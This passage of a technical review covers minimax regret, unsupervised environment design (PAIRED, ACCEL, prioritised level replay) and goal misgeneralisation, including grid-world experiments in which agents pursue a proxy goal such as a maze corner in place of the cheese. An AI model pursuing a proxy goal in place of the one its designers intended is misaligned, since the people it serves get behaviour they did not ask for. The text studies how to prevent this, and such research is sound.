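| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method beat the reference policy in all five environments, while ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic environment. ORPO earned more true reward than the worst-case method in three of the five, but Liu and colleagues chose ORPO's settings using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

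The new method did much better on worst-case value, which is what it optimises. In traffic control, for instance, its worst-case value was −268, compared with about −51,000 for ORPO at the same assumed correlation. However, the reference policy scores exactly 0 on this scale, so the maximin value must be at least 0, and training had not come close to the maximin policy. These figures also leave out state-action pairs absent from the reference policy's samples, where the adversary could lower the value without limit.

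The results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation, ρ. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of ρ in traffic control, and the trained policy earned a higher true reward than the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. They selected 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case value, so they didn't need to know the true reward to make the choice. But ρ is a guess unless the developer can measure the true reward for a sample of cases.

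As a next step, Liu and colleagues propose minimax regret over the unknown correlation ρ. A policy's regret at a given ρ would be the highest worst-case value any policy can achieve at that ρ, minus the policy's own worst-case value. The user would choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Liu and colleagues cite related work that uses minimax regret against goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. They have not tested the proposal. It applies regret only to ρ and still judges a policy by its worst-case value at any given ρ.

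Applying minimax regret directly to the rewards in this set would have the same problem as the two-room example, because the correlation places no limit on the reward for an action the reference policy never takes. If that reward could be arbitrarily high or low, every policy would have infinite maximum regret, so the user would have to add limits from another source. Neither 2026 paper tests minimax regret on learned rewards in a task where the agent must respond to events over many steps.

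## Training on the situations with the most regret, 2020–2026

Researchers have tested minimax regret on multi-step tasks, but in a different setting, where the designer knows the reward function but not which situation the agent will face. A warehouse robot, for example, will encounter arrangements of boxes that its designer never thought of. The designer can simulate many arrangements and score the robot in each, but has to decide which ones to train on.

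Researchers call each such situation a level. The levels share their states and actions but may differ in layout, so together they form an uncertain MDP. The agent has a separate regret in each level, and its return in a level is the total discounted reward it collects there.

### An adversary that designs the levels

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) match three ways of choosing training levels to three decision rules. Sampling levels at random, known as domain randomisation, corresponds to Laplace's rule of treating all states as equally likely. Training on the levels where the agent earns least corresponds to Wald's maximin. Training on the levels where the agent has the most regret corresponds to minimax regret, which they credit to Savage.

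The differences are clear when an agent has to find its way to a goal square. Walls in random positions rarely form anything like a maze. An adversary minimising the agent's return can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a level that no policy can solve. An adversary maximising regret has no reason to do this, because even the best policy earns nothing in an unsolvable level, so the regret is zero.

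Nobody knows the best policy for each new level, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the first, the protagonist. Both attempt each level several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return. A third neural network, the adversary, places the start, the goal and the walls. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase the estimated regret, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

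If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist learns that level, the adversary has to find a harder one, so the levels become more difficult as the agents improve.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches a point where the protagonist can't improve alone and the adversary and antagonist can't improve together. They acknowledge that training several agents at once may never reach such a point. If the adversary and antagonist can't improve separately but might improve together, the protagonist is only certain to do at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

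They also show when minimax regret guarantees success. Suppose reaching the goal earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on speed, and failing earns 0. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level has regret of at most 0.2, while one that fails in any solvable level has regret of at least 0.8 in that level. If some policy succeeds in every solvable level, minimax regret will select such a policy. Maximin may not, because a single unsolvable level gives every policy the same worst return of 0.

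In the experiments, agents trained by each method attempted human-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising adversary and none for those trained on random levels. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. Each method had only 50 trials per maze, and PAIRED agents still failed in most of them, but training on random levels had clearly not prepared agents for these mazes.

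### A proxy goal that usually agrees with the intended one

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied a failure they called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In a new maze, for instance, the agent might still avoid obstacles competently but head for the wrong place, rather than getting lost.

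Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is correct. Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner of its maze. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, so training does little to make the mouse prefer one to the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation.

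Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proposed minimax regret as a remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They represent an intended goal and a proxy goal with separate reward functions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing by C if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. A level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

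A fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and the fraction rises to β in deployment. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing.

### Two theorems about stopping short of the optimum

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so both theorems allow it to stop within a small distance ε of the optimum. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

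The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the optimum pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and loses more than βC under the intended goal. The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

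For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training can stop once a policy's average loss is at most 0.02. A policy that follows the proxy loses 0.5 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is low enough to stop. It would still be low enough if 4% of levels were distinguishing. If 90% of levels are distinguishing in deployment, the policy loses 0.45 on average.

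The second theorem concerns minimax regret, where an adversary chooses the distribution of levels after seeing the policy. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, so the policy's regret would be 0.5. This is above 0.02, so training couldn't stop. In general, any policy within ε of the minimax regret is also within ε of the best average return under every distribution of levels, for any α and β.

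The proof depends on the agent seeing which level it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every level by acting differently in each, so the minimax regret is zero. By contrast, the user had to choose between Careful and Short without knowing the reward function.

Because the minimax regret is zero, a policy within ε of it is within ε of optimal in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal under every distribution must meet this condition. The condition is much stricter than being within ε on average, so the same ε doesn't represent the same amount of training in the two cases. The theorems establish that minimax regret is the right target for someone who wants protection against every change in the mix of levels, but they don't show that training can reach it.

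They also show only that an agent may learn the proxy under ordinary training, not that it will. When both goals fit the agent's experience, which one it learns depends on other features of the training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a developer can use these features to predict how an agent will behave in new environments. It covers more than 100 ways of training agents and tests each on more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

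### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that agents trained on random levels needed to learn the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
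| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

They varied the share from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%. Below the thresholds in the table, the agents did well in ordinary levels and earned a high proxy score in distinguishing ones, which shows that they had learned the wrong goal rather than lacked skill.

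The researchers compared random training with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores the highest-regret levels for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could move a wall or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

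Each method used one of two estimates of regret. The first is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level minus its current average return. The second replaces the highest achieved return with the best possible one, which a separate program calculates. This can take a lot of computation even in these small mazes, and for Keys and Chests the program checks 21,600 orders in which the mouse might collect things.

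In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret learned it in all three mazes whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. At the lowest such share, 200 million steps of random training would include only about 16 distinguishing levels. ACCEL can keep such a level once it appears and fill its store with variations on it.

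Training longer on random levels was not a good substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents trained on random levels gradually learned the intended goal as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, they were less reliable after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long per step, far too little to explain the difference.

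Agents trained with maximin did poorly even in ordinary levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels stored by the return-minimising adversary were unsolvable for most of the shares tested, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels from the generator.

Regret-based training still learned the proxy goal in some cases. Every method except ACCEL with the exact calculation had a share below which it failed, and prioritised replay with the estimate from past attempts was the least reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with that estimate did worse than random training. When the researchers moved the cheese around a fixed maze, they found positions where some trained agents failed to collect it.

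A method can choose distinguishing levels only if it encounters them. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal, but still has to let the program vary the feature that matters.

In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the proxy easier to learn. When it received one copy of each, all the methods were somewhat robust, even at low shares. The extra copies made random training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The experiments are therefore good evidence that regret-based training can overcome an easily learned proxy, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary training leads an agent to pursue one.

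### Estimating regret without the best policy

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the estimate of regret. Chests are scarce in its distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance. The highest recorded return is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low.

The same thing could happen with the cheese. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is nearly 1 in any level where it could quickly reach cheese elsewhere. But if it has never reached the cheese in that level, its highest return so far is 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. The estimate works only if the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, which becomes less likely as it learns to follow the proxy more consistently. PAIRED has a similar weakness, because its estimate is 0 if both agents run to the corner.

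Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, criticise the usual estimates of regret for missing the hardest levels. One estimate scores a level highly when the agent does better than expected, but agents usually do worse than expected on hard levels. They cite *No Regrets* (2024) for the finding that such estimates favour levels the agent already solves most of the time.

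One response is to replace estimated regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves a level. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to choose levels. However, learnability is also zero for a mouse that never reaches the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied its effect on goal misgeneralisation.

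Mead and colleagues instead estimate regret from opportunities the agent had and lost. Suppose the agent's expected return at the start is 0.3, but partway through an attempt it reaches a position where its expected total return, discounted and including any reward already collected, is 0.8. In a maze without chance events, the best policy could reach that position too, so its return is at least 0.8 and the agent's regret is at least 0.5. This estimate can be made even if the agent doesn't finish the maze.

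In their experiments, agents performed better with the new estimate than with the existing ones. But it relies on a neural network's predictions of future return, and if these are too optimistic, an unsolvable level can appear to have high regret. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This could be a mistake when the agent follows a proxy, because a mouse that always ran to the corner would never solve the levels that could correct it.

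### Levels the agent sees only in part

The second theorem needs a correction when the agent can't see everything that matters about a level. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two identical doors, depending on the level, and the agent may open only one. The best policy for each level opens the door with the prize and earns 1, but an agent that can't tell the levels apart can do no better than choose at random. Its expected regret is 0.5 in both levels, and training can't reduce it.

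This can stop the agent from learning other things. If it also faces a fully visible maze in which following a proxy gives it a regret of 0.4, the adversary gets more regret from the doors and has no reason to choose the maze. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once the agent's regret is at or below the minimax regret in every level, the adversary chooses only levels where regret can't fall further, even if the agent could improve in other levels.

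Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. The agent's loss after training is at most ε plus the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest regret achievable on the levels it then faces. With the doors in the training set, that difference is 0.5 for the visible maze, so the guarantee still allows the agent to lose 0.4 by following the proxy.

The remedy is to solve the problem in rounds. After the first round, the agent keeps its behaviour in the levels the adversary chose, and a new adversary chooses from the rest. In the example, the second adversary would have only the maze left, and the agent would have to learn the intended goal there. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the minimax regret guarantee and never increases the worst regret among the levels no adversary has chosen yet. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of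 this kind for goal misgeneralisation, though their experiments use only levels the agent can see in full.

### A correct reward in rare situations

The theorems also assume that the designer can score behaviour correctly in the distinguishing levels. If the designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that went to the corner and ignored the cheese would have no measured regret in any level, so the adversary could not use regret to find levels that would correct it.

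Focusing training on rare levels with high regret can correct a proxy goal, but it can also reinforce rare mistakes in the reward function. Suppose that in one level in 10,000, a programming error gives a reward of 1 for standing still and nothing for reaching the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese loses only 0.0001 on average, so the error would have little effect on ordinary training. But the mouse's measured regret in the faulty level is 1, so a regret-based adversary would keep choosing that level until the mouse learned to stand still there.

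Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect their approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because more capable systems would be better adversaries and find rare, high-regret levels more easily. The claim about finding levels is plausible, but a better adversary would also find more levels where the reward function is wrong, so the benefit depends on the reward function improving too.

They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases, and propose that future methods treat the intended goal as only partly specified in those cases. The designer would then have a feasible reward set again. The true reward function would be a part of the level hidden from the agent, so the minimax regret might no longer be zero.

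One way to narrow that set is to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Liu and colleagues do in a second version of their worst-case method. A designer can then apply what is known about common levels to rare ones, but only if the features vary separately in the common levels.

In Cheese on a Dish, suppose the designer knows that reaching the cheese and the dish together is worth 1, but not how much of that value comes from each. In levels that separate the two, reaching either one ends the episode, so the mouse must choose. Going to either one has a maximum regret of 1, because the other might be the only one that matters. Choosing at random reduces the maximum to 0.5, and more training on these levels can't reduce it further. Asking the designer which of the two the mouse should reach would reduce it to zero.
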